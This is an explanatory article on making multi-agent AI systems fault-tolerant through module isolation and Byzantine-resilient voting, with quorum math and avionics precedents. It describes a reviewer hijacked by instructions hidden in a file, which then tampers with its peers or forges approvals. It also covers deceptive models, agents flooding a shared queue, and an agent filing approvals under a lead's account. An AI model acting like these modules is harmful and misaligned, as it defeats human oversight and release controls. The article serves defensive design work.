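# Isolating the modules of an AI system so that a faulty one can only vote

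## What isolation plus voting is meant to achieve

Isolation plus voting is a way to build a system that still gives the right output when one of its parts is faulty. Designers run several modules side by side, give each its own resources, and block the routes by which one could alter another. In an AI system, a module is any part that produces its own output, such as a model, an agent or a perception unit in a car. Each module sends its output to a voter, which turns the outputs into one decision. A faulty module can then cast a bad vote, but it cannot make the other modules cast bad votes. Aerospace engineers developed the method for flight computers, and some researchers now propose it for AI.

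### A committee of AI reviewers

A company might have five AI reviewers read each proposed change to its software and vote to approve or refuse it. The change goes live if at least three approve.

The committee is invented, but current practice is close to it. PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The AI company Anthropic left approval to people when it launched its review product in March 2026 (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). By October, its own team no longer required a human approver for every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes agents that search for bugs in parallel, other agents that vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a classifier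 that decides whether the change needs two human approvers, one or none. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote.

Suppose the five reviewers share a working folder and a single login to the service that stores the code. An attacker who gains control of just one reviewer, perhaps through instructions hidden in a file it reads, can then push a bad change through. The compromised reviewer can swap the copy of the change that the other four are about to read for a harmless one, edit the instructions they load when they start, or replace the test results they rely on. It can also bypass them by filing two more approvals itself, since the service has no way to distinguish reviewers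 who share a login.

Shared logins cause trouble even without an attacker. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes an audit by Adam Manji, technical lead at the fintech startup Bashi AI. The audit covered a period when every merge (the step that adds a change to the main code) needed a second person's approval. Of the 263 merges, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had filed under Manji's account, and GitHub, the code-hosting service, logged each one as Manji's own. Manji had kept no record of which approvals were personal decisions and which were the agent's, so the company could not tell whether a second person had approved any of those 71 merges.

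If each reviewer has its own login, its own memory, a read-only copy of the change, and one outgoing channel that carries only "approve" or "refuse", the compromised reviewer can only approve a bad change, refuse a good one, or fail to vote. In each case, it controls one vote in five.

The harm one vote can do depends on how votes are counted. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) simulated a committee of five validators checking software tasks, where each sound validator was right 70% of the time. When one validator always approved, less than 1% of bad work got through under every voting policy they tried. But their rules give every validator a veto, so one that always blocked stopped all the good work.

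That veto also accounts for much of the reassuring first figure. With four of the five validators compromised and unanimity required, 14.8% of bad work passed, so a single sound validator must approve about 15% of it. At that rate, if validators err independently and a plain three-of-five majority decides with no veto, five sound validators would pass about 2.6% of bad work. Replacing one of them with a validator that always approves would raise that to about 11%, so a fault confined to one vote can still let through about four times as much bad work. The validators were random draws, not language models, so these figures reflect the voting rules and not the quality of real AI reviewers.

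### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have established terms for what goes wrong in such a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. Here, a fault is a defect or compromise in one module, whether accidental or deliberate. An error is the wrong data or decision that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the whole system does not deliver the correct service.

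A fault may lie dormant for a long time. Suppose someone has planted an instruction in one reviewer's settings to approve anything that touches the payment code. Nothing happens until a bad change to that code arrives and the reviewer approves it, which is an error. If the change goes live, the system has failed. If three other reviewers refuse it, the voter blocks the change and the company's customers are unaffected.

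A common-mode failure occurs when several modules fail together from one cause. For example, five reviewers built on the same model may all overlook the same kind of security hole, in which case five votes give little more protection than one.

### Containment and masking

Isolation plus voting is meant to achieve two things that people often confuse, although either is possible without the other. The first is containment, which means that a fault in one module does not change the state or behaviour of another. The second is masking, which means that the system's output is right even when some of the votes are wrong.

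Suppose the five reviewers are perfectly sealed off from one another but all run on the same model. A change arrives with a subtle flaw that this model tends to miss, and four of them approve it. The bad change goes live even though no reviewer touched another's files, login or memory, and no attacker was involved. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this case, in which enough modules to carry the vote follow every rule of the voting protocol and still endorse a wrong decision.

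If the reviewers share a folder again, a compromised reviewer could corrupt one colleague's notes, leading both to approve a bad change. The other three, who happen not to have opened those notes, would refuse it. The output would be correct, so masking would have held even though containment had already failed. Anyone who watched only the decisions would think the committee was working properly until the corruption reached a third reviewer.

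Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical designs usually combine it with error detection. A committee's good record of decisions is therefore weak evidence that faults are contained. Someone judging the committee has to find out separately whether one reviewer can affect another and how often several are wrong at once.

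Containment and masking support each other. Containment limits a single compromise to one bad vote. Masking then works as long as that vote, plus any mistaken votes from sound reviewers, falls short of the number needed to carry the decision.

### The idea in flight computers

The idea of giving isolation and voting separate jobs comes from aircraft and spacecraft. In 1994 Lala and Harper summed up two decades of experience, including that of their employer, the Draper Laboratory, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*. Early designers often overlooked how faults and errors spread from one computer to the next, and assumed that spare computers were enough to make a system fault-tolerant. This made it easy to build a redundant system that failed more often than a single computer would have.

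Lala and Harper start from the fault-containment region, a set of components that keeps working correctly whatever goes wrong outside it, and whose own faults cannot make hardware outside it fail. Each region needs its own power supply and clock, and the connections between regions need enough electrical isolation to withstand a short circuit at the highest voltage inside. Where a weapon might hit or water might get in, the regions must also sit in different parts of the vehicle. Isolating every chip or circuit board this way would be too expensive, so in practice a region is a whole computer. This isolation lets engineers treat random hardware failures in different regions as independent, an assumption their reliability calculations depend on.

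A computer that has failed behind a perfect electrical barrier can still send a wrong number across it, because the computer is supposed to send numbers. Isolation keeps the fault from spreading but doesn't stop the erroneous data, so Lala and Harper use voting at several stages, which they call voting planes. A vote on the sensor readings keeps a broken sensor from distorting the calculations. A vote between the computers keeps a failed one from passing bad data to the rest. A vote on the outputs, backed by a hardware interlock that only a majority of the computers can switch, lets the working computers shut off a failed one. A last vote at the actuator, the device that moves the control surface, catches errors introduced on the way there. In the software company, the counterpart of the interlock would be a deployment key that no reviewer holds and that only three approvals can release.

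Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, written for NASA, also requires a containment region to prevent errors from spreading. Lala and Harper's narrower definition, which omits this requirement, suits AI better, because a reviewer's vote has to leave its region to be of any use, and isolation cannot block only the wrong votes.

Flight computers and AI reviewers differ in two ways that affect how much of this carries over. The first is how quickly they must act. An aircraft may need a correct control input every few dozen milliseconds, so its computers have to mask an error at once and leave the diagnosis for later. A software change can usually wait an hour, so the committee has time to stop and ask a person.

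The other difference is that a committee of identical AI reviewers starts with a problem the flight engineers had not solved. Voting among identical computers works well against random hardware faults, which strike one machine at a time, and Lala and Harper regarded those faults as a solved problem. They thought redundancy was of little if any use against the remaining problem, common-mode failure, and their analysis of it left out deliberate faults such as Trojan horses and viruses. An AI model's mistakes look much more like design faults than burnt-out components, because every copy of the model carries them. An attacker can also target all five reviewers at once by hiding persuasive text in the change they must all read.

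### The proposal for AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, carry the method over to AI. They cite Butler's primer and point to the Space Shuttle, which flew four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software in case a bug took out all four. The "Byzantine" of their title is a term from distributed computing. A Byzantine fault is one under which a module may do anything at all, including telling different peers different things. A model that deceives its operators fits that description better than it fits the older picture of a machine that simply stops.

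In this design, several modules receive the same input and each proposes an answer or an action. A consensus layer compares the proposals and selects one, either through a dedicated voter or through messages between the modules. Under the field's standard rule, a system needs 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. The modules run on separate hardware or in isolated computing environments, and a supervisor can restart a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

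The central claim of deVadoss and Artzt is that each module should be isolated, so that its failure does not directly corrupt the others, and that modules should interact only through the consensus mechanism. A faulty module can then affect the outcome only by trying to sway the vote, an attempt they say "will fail if the majority (or supermajority) are correct".

Isolation is meant to contain a fault, and they state it as a requirement on the builder. Voting is meant to mask the fault, which works only if enough modules are correct. How many is enough depends on the threshold. Under the committee's three-of-five rule, a correct majority can stop a bad change. If two approvals sufficed, two wrong votes would let it through against three correct ones. If the rule required four approvals, two wrong refusals would block a good change, and the company would need four correct reviewers to release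 it.

The paper makes an architectural argument that a system built this way would resist a faulty minority, but it contains no experiments. The design's value depends on how often real AI models stay in the minority when they err, which the paper does not measure. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one flaw can flip more than f modules together, and that modules sharing a bad objective may consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend using modules with different architectures, training data and algorithms, ideally from different vendors. That is sensible advice, but a builder has to measure whether such modules fail at different times.

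They also acknowledge that tolerating a single fault can take four times the computing power, that voting adds delay, and that the voting logic may have bugs of its own. They conclude that consensus should complement the work of making each model safe. In *AI safety*, a companion article for lawyers, Artzt and deVadoss go further and call attempts to force safety into a single model futile. The more modest position is sounder, since voting works only if most of the models are right.

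### Three kinds of system

What a vote can achieve depends on what the modules do, and three arrangements are common in AI.

**Replicated perception or control modules** most closely resemble the flight computer. A self-driving car might run separate modules on camera, lidar and radar data, each proposing to brake, swerve or continue. These options are few and easy to compare. deVadoss and Artzt describe five such modules, four of which classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. This is the right result if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the vote has overruled the only correct module. Even here, then, designers may want one module's alarm to count for more than one vote.

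With only two modules, the system can detect an error but cannot mask it, because a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of two redundant models that control a robotic arm, where conflicting movement instructions trigger an alert for human review.

Votes are harder to count when **several language models answer one question**, because two correct answers may share hardly any wording. A person or program has to decide whether answers match, and if a model does this, it becomes one more module that can be faulty. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common set of options before the vote. The review committee does this by reducing every review to "approve" or "refuse", which discards the reasons. A reviewer that has found a real security hole and can point to the line of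 code gets one vote, the same as each of four reviewers that saw nothing.

**Agents doing different jobs** are the hardest case for the method. Suppose one agent plans a change, another writes it, another tests it and another deploys it. Isolation still makes sense, because the tester should not be able to rewrite the planner's files. But no two agents answer the same question, so none can outvote the tester when it is wrong. The next agent takes the tester's wrong output as input, and in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure then counts as a fault for the next.

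The review committee ends up in this arrangement as soon as its members specialise. If one reviewer looks for security holes while the others check speed, style, licences and documentation, their four approvals give no reason to overrule the security reviewer's refusal. In the process Wang describes, an open finding from the separate security review therefore blocks the merge by itself.

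## Choosing which faults to survive and how many modules that takes

How many modules a system needs depends on how many faulty ones it must survive at once, which engineers write as f, and on how badly each may fail. The mildest fault is a silent stop, in which a reviewer crashes or its provider has an outage and no vote arrives. A consistent wrong answer is worse. The reviewer approves a bad change, and everyone who receives its vote receives the same one. The worst is a Byzantine fault, in which the reviewer may send "approve" to one peer, "refuse" to another and nothing to a third.

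If modules fail only by stopping, f + 1 of them are enough to survive f faults, because every answer that arrives is right and at least one module will still be running to give it. The system only needs a deadline after which it treats silence as a fault. Few AI systems can rely on their modules failing this way. deVadoss and Artzt reject Paxos and Raft, two protocols for computers that fail only by stopping, because an AI module may produce misleading output while it appears to run normally.

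When modules can give wrong answers, the right answers have to outnumber the wrong ones. Surviving f faults then takes 2f + 1 modules, so three for one fault and five for two. This figure assumes that the sound modules all work from the same input and that there is a trusted voter, a single mechanism that takes one vote from each module and whose count everyone accepts. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), point out that a faulty sensor can send different readings to different computers and so make the working ones disagree. In the review committee, the service that stores the code can meet both conditions by giving every reviewer the same frozen copy and recording one vote per login.

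Without a trusted voter, the modules have to agree among themselves on who voted for what, and the number rises to 3f + 1.

| What a faulty module may do | Modules needed | For one fault | For two faults | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop silently | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | A deadline exposes the silence |
| Send everyone the same wrong answer | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | Trusted voter, same input for all |
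| Send different peers different answers | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | No trusted voter needed |

Which row applies depends more on how the modules are connected than on the model. Even an attacker who fully controls a reviewer cannot make it send different votes to two peers if its only outgoing channel leads to a trusted voter. A five-member committee that requires three approvals therefore survives two such reviewers, provided the other three judge correctly and the voter itself does not fail. A company that cannot accept this dependence on the voter has to use the last row.

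Assuming the worst can also make a system easier to certify. Lala and Harper consider a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, built from computers that each fail once in ten thousand hours. A designer who plans only for likely faults has to convince a certifying authority that fewer than one fault in 100,000 is of a kind the design doesn't cover. A design that survives any behaviour by a faulty computer needs no such proof. The argument is stronger for language models, since nobody can list all the ways one might go wrong.

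### Why three modules fail and four succeed

Suppose the company distrusts any central voter, so each of three reviewers, A, B and C, controls releases to one data centre. Each reviewer collects the other two votes, adds its own, and releases the change if it counts at least two approvals. The data centres must run the same software, so sound reviewers must reach the same count, which requires them to have the same record of A's vote. Since A may be faulty, B and C also tell each other what A sent them.

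Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that this exchange does not help. They told the story with a general who sends orders to two lieutenants, where any one of the three may be a traitor. With reviewers, it goes like this:

1. A is sound and sends "approve" to both peers. C is faulty and reports to B that A sent "refuse". B has to record "approve", because that is a sound module's real vote.
2. Now suppose A is the faulty one. It sends "approve" to B and "refuse" to C. C is sound and truthfully reports to B that A sent "refuse".
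3. B has received exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must record "approve" in both.
4. By the same reasoning, C must record "refuse" whenever A sends it "refuse", whatever B reports.
5. So when A is faulty, B records "approve" and C records "refuse". If B itself approves the change and C itself refuses it, B counts two approvals and releases it, while C counts two refusals and does not.

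One faulty module has split two sound ones, even though they compared what they received.

A fourth reviewer, D, solves the problem. A sends its vote to B, C and D. Each of them forwards what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three reports it holds, one direct and two forwarded. A missing message counts as "refuse". If A is sound and votes "approve" but D is faulty and forwards a false "refuse", B and C each hold two approvals and one refusal, so both record "approve". If A is faulty and sends "approve" to B and C but "refuse" to D, the three sound reviewers forward these votes unchanged, so each holds two approvals and one refusal and records "approve". Whatever mixture of votes A sends, B, C and D hold the same three reports and record the same result.

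In general, no method lets 3f modules survive f faulty ones. Suppose a method let six modules survive two faulty ones. Three computers could then run two modules each. One faulty computer would spoil at most two modules, which the method survives, so three computers would survive one fault. That is impossible, and the same argument works for any f. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement is no easier, so the limit still applies when the modules output speeds or steering angles that only have to be close.

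Digital signatures reduce the number of modules needed. If A signs its votes and nobody can forge its signature, B and C can show each other the conflicting votes it sent them and conclude that A is faulty. Three modules can then survive one fault, as long as they use a deadline to detect missing messages.

Lala and Harper write that it is not rare for a component to contradict itself in this way, since a weak transmitter can cause two receivers to read the same signal differently. Their laboratory arrived at the 3f + 1 rule for clocks in 1973, after its engineers had observed clocks failing like this. AI agents can fail this way without broken hardware, because a model that writes a separate message to each peer can contradict itself by accident.

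### How large a quorum has to be

A quorum is the number of matching votes the system needs before it acts. It has to be large enough that two conflicting decisions can never both reach it.

Take N modules, of which up to f may be Byzantine, and a quorum of q. Two groups of q voters have 2q places between them, but there are only N modules to fill those places, so at least 2q − N modules belong to both groups. A sound module votes only one way. If the two groups back conflicting decisions, every module in both must therefore be faulty, and at most f are. A conflict is impossible once 2q − N is greater than f, which gives

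q > (N + f)/2.

Imbs and Raynal (2015), in *Simple and Efficient Reliable Broadcast in the Presence of Byzantine Processes*, prove this as a lemma and show that it reduces the number of messages needed. With 21 computers, two of which may be faulty, 12 matching messages are enough, whereas waiting for all but two computers would require 19. For the common case of N = 3f + 1, the rule gives a quorum of 2f + 1, which *Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a consensus protocol, confirms by counting modules. Two conflicting quorums would each contain at least f + 1 sound modules, with none in common. Adding the f faulty ones gives 3f + 2 modules, one more than the system has.

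The system must also be able to reach its quorum when up to f modules never answer, so q can be at most N − f. Both conditions can hold only if N is greater than 3f, so counting votes also leads to the 3f + 1 rule.

The same counting works for a mixture of faults. If another b modules may be down, q cannot exceed N − f − b, and N must be greater than 3f + 2b. He and Yu cite a bound from a protocol called Basilic that has these two terms plus one for deceitful modules. A committee that must survive one Byzantine reviewer and one outage needs six members and a quorum of four. If its designers treated the outage as a second Byzantine fault, they would need seven members.

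Storing records can require more modules. The committee might keep its log of votes on several servers, some of which could be faulty. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, prove that tolerating f faulty servers takes more than 3f servers if the records carry signatures and more than 4f if they do not. For one fault, that is five servers without signatures instead of four. The extra server is needed because a reader can recognise an unsigned record as true only by the number of servers that return it, so among the servers used for both the write and the read, the sound ones must outnumber the faulty ones.

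deVadoss and Artzt are inconsistent about the quorum. They take five modules and one possible fault, and ask for four matching votes to be safe. They then allow the system to act after "at least 3 (or 4)" modules sign off. The three comes from 2f + 1, which is the right quorum for four modules but not for five. For five, q must be greater than (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so the quorum is four.

If a car has five planning modules and a quorum of three, one faulty module can make the car brake and swerve at once. Suppose modules A and B vote to swerve, C and D vote to brake, and E is faulty. E sends "swerve" to the steering unit and "brake" to the brake unit, so each unit counts three matching votes and acts. With a quorum of four, neither unit can act on these votes. Two conflicting commands can't both get four votes, because any two groups of four out of five share at least three modules, at most one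 of those is faulty, and a working module votes for only one command.

Three out of five is safe if a trusted voter counts each vote once, because E then cannot vote twice. The review committee can therefore use a three-approval rule. If the company replaced the voter with messages between reviewers, it would have to raise the threshold to four, and the fifth reviewer would no longer let the committee tolerate more faults. Four, five or six modules can survive only one Byzantine fault. Surviving two takes seven modules and a quorum of five.

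These rules prevent two conflicting decisions, but they don't guarantee that the decision is right, since sound modules may together endorse a wrong one. They also depend on what the builder counts as a fault. Malkhi and Reiter note that an attacker who can break into one server can often break into others with the same hardware and software. Twelve reviewers could survive three separate Byzantine faults. But if they run on three base models, four reviewers to each, one compromised model makes four reviewers faulty, and surviving four faults takes more than twelve reviewers. If the same twelve ran on four base models, three to each, they could survive the compromise of one model.

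### What voting does to the error rate

The fault rules give a guarantee as long as no more than f modules are faulty. They don't give the chance that this holds.

Suppose three modules each give a wrong answer with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together these make

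3p² − 2p³.

If each of three modules is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time, about a thirtieth of the single-module rate. The benefit shrinks as the modules get worse and disappears at an error rate of 50%. Above that, voting increases the error rate. For example, if each module is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

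A reviewer with a low average error rate can still be wrong more often than not on some kinds of change. Suppose each reviewer errs on 10% of changes overall but misses 70% of subtle login flaws. A majority of three would miss 78% of those flaws. A company that tracked only the overall error rate could see it fall with voting and not notice that more of these rare, serious flaws were getting through. The relevant p is therefore the error rate for the kind of change under review.

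The formula also assumes a perfect voter. If each module is wrong 10% of the time, a voter that spoils more than about 7% of decisions makes three modules worse than one. A program that counts approvals can easily stay below that limit. If a language model decides which answers match, someone should measure its error rate. Assuming that the modules' errors are independent is a much bigger assumption, and AI models with similar training often violate it, so the 2.8% error rate for three modules is optimistic.

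More modules also mean more faults. Lala and Harper warn that redundancy by itself guarantees only "a higher fault arrival rate". If each module is independently wrong in 10% of cases, at least one of three is wrong in 27% of cases, and at least one of five in 41%. A company that used five modules and sent every split vote to a person would have people reviewing about two changes in five. It would do better to let the majority decide routine changes and reserve human review for those where a mistake would be serious.

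### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

A majority vote treats a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally bad, which they seldom are. In deVadoss and Artzt's plastic-bag example, four modules that report a bag outvote one that reports a person. The example presents the dissenting module as mistaken, but the car cannot verify this.

What the car should do depends on how likely the lone module is to be right and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one such object in ten is a person and the rest are bags. Each module misses a person 20% of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 1% of the time, and the modules err independently. A four-to-one split in favour of "bag" then occurs for 0.64% of people and 4.8% of bags. With nine bags for every person, the chance that this object is a person is about 1.5%. If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as braking for a bag,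 the car should brake whenever that chance exceeds 0.1%, so it should brake here despite the four-to-one vote.

With the same invented error rates, the number of alarms needed to trigger the brakes has these effects:

| Alarms needed to brake | People missed | Needless braking for bags | Faulty modules that can force braking | Faulty modules that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.03% | 4.9% | 1 | 5 |
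| Two of five | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.001% | 3 | 3 |
| Five of five | 67% | almost none | 5 | 1 |

If missing a person is a thousand times as bad as braking needlessly, braking on a single alarm is the best of these rules. If it is only fifty times as bad, waiting for two alarms is better. Waiting for a majority is a poor choice in either case, because it misses almost one person in seventeen.

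If a single alarm is enough to stop the car, one broken module can stop it at any time. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this and suggest compromises such as requiring two out of three modules to agree. A graded response seems better where the system allows it. One alarm could make the car slow down and check again, and a second could trigger full braking. Designers should also be careful with the supervisor that deVadoss and Artzt propose, which restarts modules that the others keep outvoting. If one module is better than its peers at spotting people, they would keep outvoting it and the supervisor would keep restarting it.

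deVadoss and Artzt argue that consensus protocols lean towards caution, since they do not act without a quorum. This is true only if doing nothing is safe. For a moving car, "continue" is also an action, and in their example it has four votes out of five, which meets even the strict Byzantine quorum. The quorum rule keeps the modules from reaching two decisions, and has no bearing on which mistake is worse. Designers have to build that in separately, by making the dangerous option harder to approve than the safe one.

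Releasing a change is usually the dangerous option for the review committee. deVadoss and Artzt suggest unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones, which suits this committee. A change to the payment code could need all five approvals, while a spelling correction in a help page needs three. Under unanimity, a single faulty reviewer can block every payment change, so the company needs a person who can investigate a lone refusal and overrule it.

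### Safe defaults

Sometimes no option gets enough votes, because the modules may split or some may not answer in time. The system then needs a default that its designers chose in advance. Lamport and colleagues had their lieutenants retreat if no order arrived. For the review committee, the natural default is to leave the change out and call a person. DeVadoss and Artzt likewise recommend handing off to a human or to a safe mode.

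A default action is useful only if it leaves the system in a safe situation. Lala and Harper describe the automatic landing systems of early jumbo jets, which had to work in zero visibility. At 100 feet, the last point at which a safe default existed, the pilot checked whether the system could still survive a fault. If it couldn't, the pilot broke off the landing and climbed away. Below that height, the system had to keep working until touchdown. A software company can do a similar check before a step it cannot undo, such as deleting an old customer database, by confirming that enough reviewers are running.

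The Space Shuttle's computers were required to remain able to carry out the mission after any one failure and to bring the crew home after any two. Four reviewers with a trusted voter and a quorum of three come close to meeting this requirement. If one reviewer wrongly approves a bad change, the other three can refuse it. If two do, they are still one vote short, and the change waits for a person.

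Defaults can also help an attacker. Someone who wants to keep a security hole open can silence two of those four reviewers, which delays the urgent repair along with everything else. The committee therefore needs a quick way to refer changes to a person when they are dangerous to delay.

### The price in computation and delay

Surviving one arbitrary fault requires four times the computation, and surviving two requires seven times. Lala and Harper report that managing the redundancy can also take up as much as half of a fault-tolerant computer's capacity.

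Without a trusted voter, the number of messages grows quickly. With four modules, the forwarding scheme takes nine messages to establish one module's vote, three from that module and six between the others. With seven modules and two faults, it takes 156. Lamport and colleagues add that with f faults, information must in the worst case pass through a chain of f + 1 messages, and that no method can shorten this chain.

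For AI reviewers, these messages add less delay than the model calls. Forwarding "approve" takes a fraction of a second, while a careful review may take minutes. Requiring four votes out of five instead of all five can shorten the delay, because the group doesn't have to wait for the slowest reviewer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that when one module proposes an answer and the others vote on it, a faulty proposer forces the group to start again with a new one, and several faulty proposers in a row can make a decision very slow. In their alternative, all the modules that write answers work in parallel, and a separate group scores the results.

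Tolerating one fault can take less than four times the computation. The 3f + 1 rule counts separate fault-containment regions that exchange messages, and not all of them have to run the expensive part of the system. Lala and Harper's laboratory built flight computers with only three processors and used simple devices that only copied and passed on data as the remaining regions. An AI system could similarly use three models, which is enough to outvote one wrong answer, plus a few small relay programs on separate machines. The company would then pay for three reviews instead of four, and the relays would be simple enough to check line by line.

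## Cutting the paths by which one module can reach another

The fault rules count faulty modules, so they hold only if a fault stays in the module where it began. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each reviewer in a committee of five, independently of the others. If the reviewers cannot reach one another, the attacker gains a majority about once in 100,000 attempts. If one compromised reviewer can take over the other four, the chance rises to 4.9%, which is worse than the 1% for a single reviewer working alone. Even if the takeover works only one time in a hundred, the attacker is about fifty times as likely to gain a majority as with perfect isolation. A company should therefore look for paths between reviewers before it pays for a sixth or seventh reviewer.

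### Listing what the modules share

In most systems almost every component can affect every other indirectly, as the computer scientist John Rushby points out in *Composition of Critical Properties*. Nobody can trace all those indirect effects, so Rushby advises designers to look at the direct connections. For a committee of AI modules, that comes down to a list of shared resources:

1. Write down everything each module runs on, reads, writes or draws from. Include what it loads at start-up, what it keeps between tasks and what it learned from in training.
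2. Mark every item that appears under more than one module. Note which modules can change it, use it up, or see that another module has changed it.
3. Remove the item if the modules can work without it. Otherwise give each module its own copy, or let all of them read it and none of them write to it.
4. If several modules must write to the same thing, put a small program in front of it that keeps their parts separate.
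5. Look behind each copy for something the modules still share, such as one administrator's account that controls five separate folders.

For the review committee, the list might look like this:

| Shared resource | What a faulty reviewer can do with it | How to cut the path |
|---|---|---|
| Server, power supply | Crash the machine the others run on | Separate servers |
| Memory | Overwrite another reviewer's data | Separate virtual machines |
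| Processor time, usage quotas | Use them up, so that others miss the deadline | A fixed share for each reviewer |
| Logins | Act or vote as another reviewer | One login each, with the fewest rights that work |
| Files and long-term memory | Change what another reviewer reads or remembers | Read-only copy of the change, private notes |
| Tools and package caches | Replace a tool the others will run, or leave messages | Read-only, or one copy each |
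| Text | Put instructions into another reviewer's context | Let only "approve" or "refuse" out |
| Training data | Pass a trait to a reviewer trained on its output | Train no reviewer on a peer's output |

The modules cannot change a read-only resource, but whoever updates it can still affect all of them at once. The company should let only people, or a build process outside the committee, change the reviewers' instructions and tools.

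*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a standard for isolating programs that share a computer. A fault in one program should be contained as well as it would be if each program had its own processor and devices, joined only by dedicated lines. A second version of the standard, which is easier to check, requires that the behaviour and speed of one program not depend on what the others do. Rushby notes that this version needs an exception for messages the designers intend. The committee's only such message is the vote, which goes to the voter, so a reviewer should work in the same way and at the same speed whether its neighbours are idle, busy or hostile.

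### Hardware, memory and processor time

Lala and Harper require separate power supplies, electrical isolation and a separate clock for each flight computer. Separate clocks make it harder to keep the computers in step, so in their laboratory's design each computer works out the time for itself from a majority vote among several clocks, and no single clock can stop them all. None of these measures stops wrong data from arriving over a permitted line.

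In a data centre, shared hardware can be hard to detect. Five virtual machines may all run on one physical server, and five reviewers may all call one provider's models. A single outage would then stop the whole committee. The company has to ask its suppliers where each reviewer runs, because this may not be visible from inside the virtual machine.

Giving every function its own computer is expensive. Rushby reports that the major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors, and the industry wanted several functions to share a processor. Sharing gave faults new ways to spread from one function to another. The Phobos I spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into memory used by a critical flight-control function. Another spacecraft, Clementine, was lost when a software fault sent garbage over an unguarded connection and an attached device treated it as a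 command to fire all the thrusters.

**Partitioning in space** closes routes like these. A partition is a share of a computer that holds one program, and software in one partition must not be able to change another partition's code or private data, or control its devices. A memory management unit, the part of the processor that checks each memory address against a table of what the running program may use, usually enforces this. A small trusted program called the kernel controls those tables. Each pair of partitions that exchange messages needs its own buffer, because in a shared buffer one sender could overwrite another's message. The committee's voter likewise needs a separate slot for each reviewer, which only that reviewer can fill.

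**Partitioning in time** means that one program cannot affect when, how fast or how regularly another gets a shared service. The kernel sets a timer when it gives a program the processor and takes the processor back when the time is up. This is not enough if the program still holds something the others need, such as a lock on a disk. The kernel could break the lock, but the data might then be half-written. Rushby solves this by having a separate partition own the device and serve the others, so that none of them can block it. If the reviewers run their tests against one database, a small separate service should likewise control the database and handle their requests.

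AI agents can exhaust a shared resource even when no one is attacking the system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they started background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Reviewers that share one usage quota with a model provider could use up the quota and block one another in the same way.

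Partitioning gives no protection when the shared processor breaks. It also allows some reads that are unsafe for AI modules. In one of Rushby's examples, two programs take turns using the same scratch memory and neither clears it. This is acceptable on an aircraft because engineers have verified that neither program uses what it finds there. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) quotes a passage from DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, that likewise requires protection against writing "at a minimum".

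Nobody can verify that a language model will ignore text it comes across. A non-faulty reviewer module that finds another module's old notes in its workspace may read them and act on them. AI modules therefore need a strict rule from computer security, under which no module can read what another has left behind. The simplest way to follow it is to start each review in a fresh workspace and delete it afterwards.

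**Software fault isolation** protects memory by rewriting the program instead of relying on the hardware. It suits a program that loads plug-ins from other suppliers into its own memory. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues gave each untrusted plug-in its own block of memory, whose addresses all begin with the same digits. They inserted two instructions before any instruction that might write or jump outside the block, to replace the first digits of the address with the plug-in's own. A stray write can then damage only the plug-in's own memory. When the code loads, a separate checker rejects it if any of the inserted instructions are missing.

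The isolation slowed the test programs by about 4% on average. A call between a plug-in and the main program took about one microsecond, compared with 200 for a call between separately protected programs. In four database queries that relied on plug-ins, the isolation added 2% to 6% to the running time, against an estimated 19% to 39% for the conventional method.

The faster version does not block reads. Blocking them as well raised the average slowdown to 22% on one type of machine and 18% on the other. Memory protection also doesn't stop a plug-in from calling the operating system to delete a file that the main program needs. Wahbe and colleagues send such calls to trusted code that checks whether they should be allowed. This gap matters more for an AI agent, which does most of its work by calling other programs.

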